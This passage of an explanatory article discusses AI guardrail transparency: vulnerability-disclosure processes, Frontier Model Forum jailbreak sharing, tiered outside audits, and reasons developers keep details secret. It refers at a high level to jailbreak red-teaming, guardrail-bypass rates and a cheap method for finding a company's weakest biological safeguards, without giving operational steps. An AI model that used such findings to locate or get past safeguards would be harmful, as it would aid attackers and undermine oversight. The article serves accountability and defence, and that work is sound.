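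They want companies to accept reports all year, publish the criteria for rating them, allow appeals to an independent expert, and keep secret only the details that would help an attacker. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive each report, rate it, warn every affected company at once and set a deadline for publication. Software security has had a similar body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into CERT/CC's existing process.

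Developers already exchange some of this information among themselves. *Progress Update*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that the Forum's members have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks under a confidential agreement. This probably helps members fix their models faster, but it doesn't help non-members such as SpaceXAI and DeepSeek. The public also cannot find out how often members use the agreement.

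### The case for outside audits

Brundage and colleagues want to replace these separate arrangements with audits. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims against confidential evidence, including the model's internal workings, company records and interviews with staff. They argue that publishing more documents would not be enough, because some details ought to stay secret and others need an expert to interpret them. Other industries have learned not to rely on companies to assess themselves.

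Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge one particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them in any important way. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all leading developers and the second, soon, for the most advanced. They say the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

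For guardrails, even the second level would be a considerable improvement. An auditor could find out how many red teams the company hired, whether it reported all of their results or only the best, and whether testers faced the same classifiers as customers. No outsider can learn this from a system card. SecureBio's report covers some of these points for one domain, but OpenAI chose which versions to provide.

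Audits can fail too. A company that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, and an auditor with a checklist can approve a guardrail that any competent red team would quickly break. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a public body to oversee auditors, as the United States has for accountants. Several contributors work for organisations that might do such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal. A deeper difficulty is that financial auditors apply accounting rules, whereas guardrail auditors would have to choose their own units and pass marks until there are agreed standards.

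### Reasons for keeping details secret

Developers have legitimate reasons for publishing less than outsiders want. The Frontier Model Forum worries that too much detail could show attackers how to proceed. A full description of a working jailbreak certainly would, but the number of testers, the hours they spent and the share of requests that got past the guardrails would help an attacker very little. FAR.AI published these kinds of results without the operational details, and offers the complete version to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

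Biological guardrails are an awkward exception, because a table that shows which company's are weakest would also help a terrorist choose which company to try first. Without the table, an attacker could still find this out for a few hundred dollars using FAR.AI's method, but customers and governments would not know. When a weakness is new and the developer can fix it, delaying publication briefly avoids most of the danger.

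Trade secrets are a stronger reason for hiding how a classifier works than for hiding how well it works. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their networks. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most valuable material on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and publishing a redacted report. That would work as long as the agreement protects the material without letting the company suppress unfavourable conclusions. Otherwise, the public would learn only about the audits that went well.

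The third worry is that fixed rules would soon preserve outdated practice. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend any particular combination of safeguards because the right one depends on the model and how people use it. This is a good objection to a law that requires, for instance, a certain type of classifier, but it has much less force against a duty to report how a company tested whatever it chose to build. Brundage and colleagues would also attach conditions to every audit finding, which would lapse automatically when those conditions no longer held. An auditor who had approved GPT-6.2 Astra's guardrails in early November would then have to review them again as soon as OpenAI replaced a classifier.
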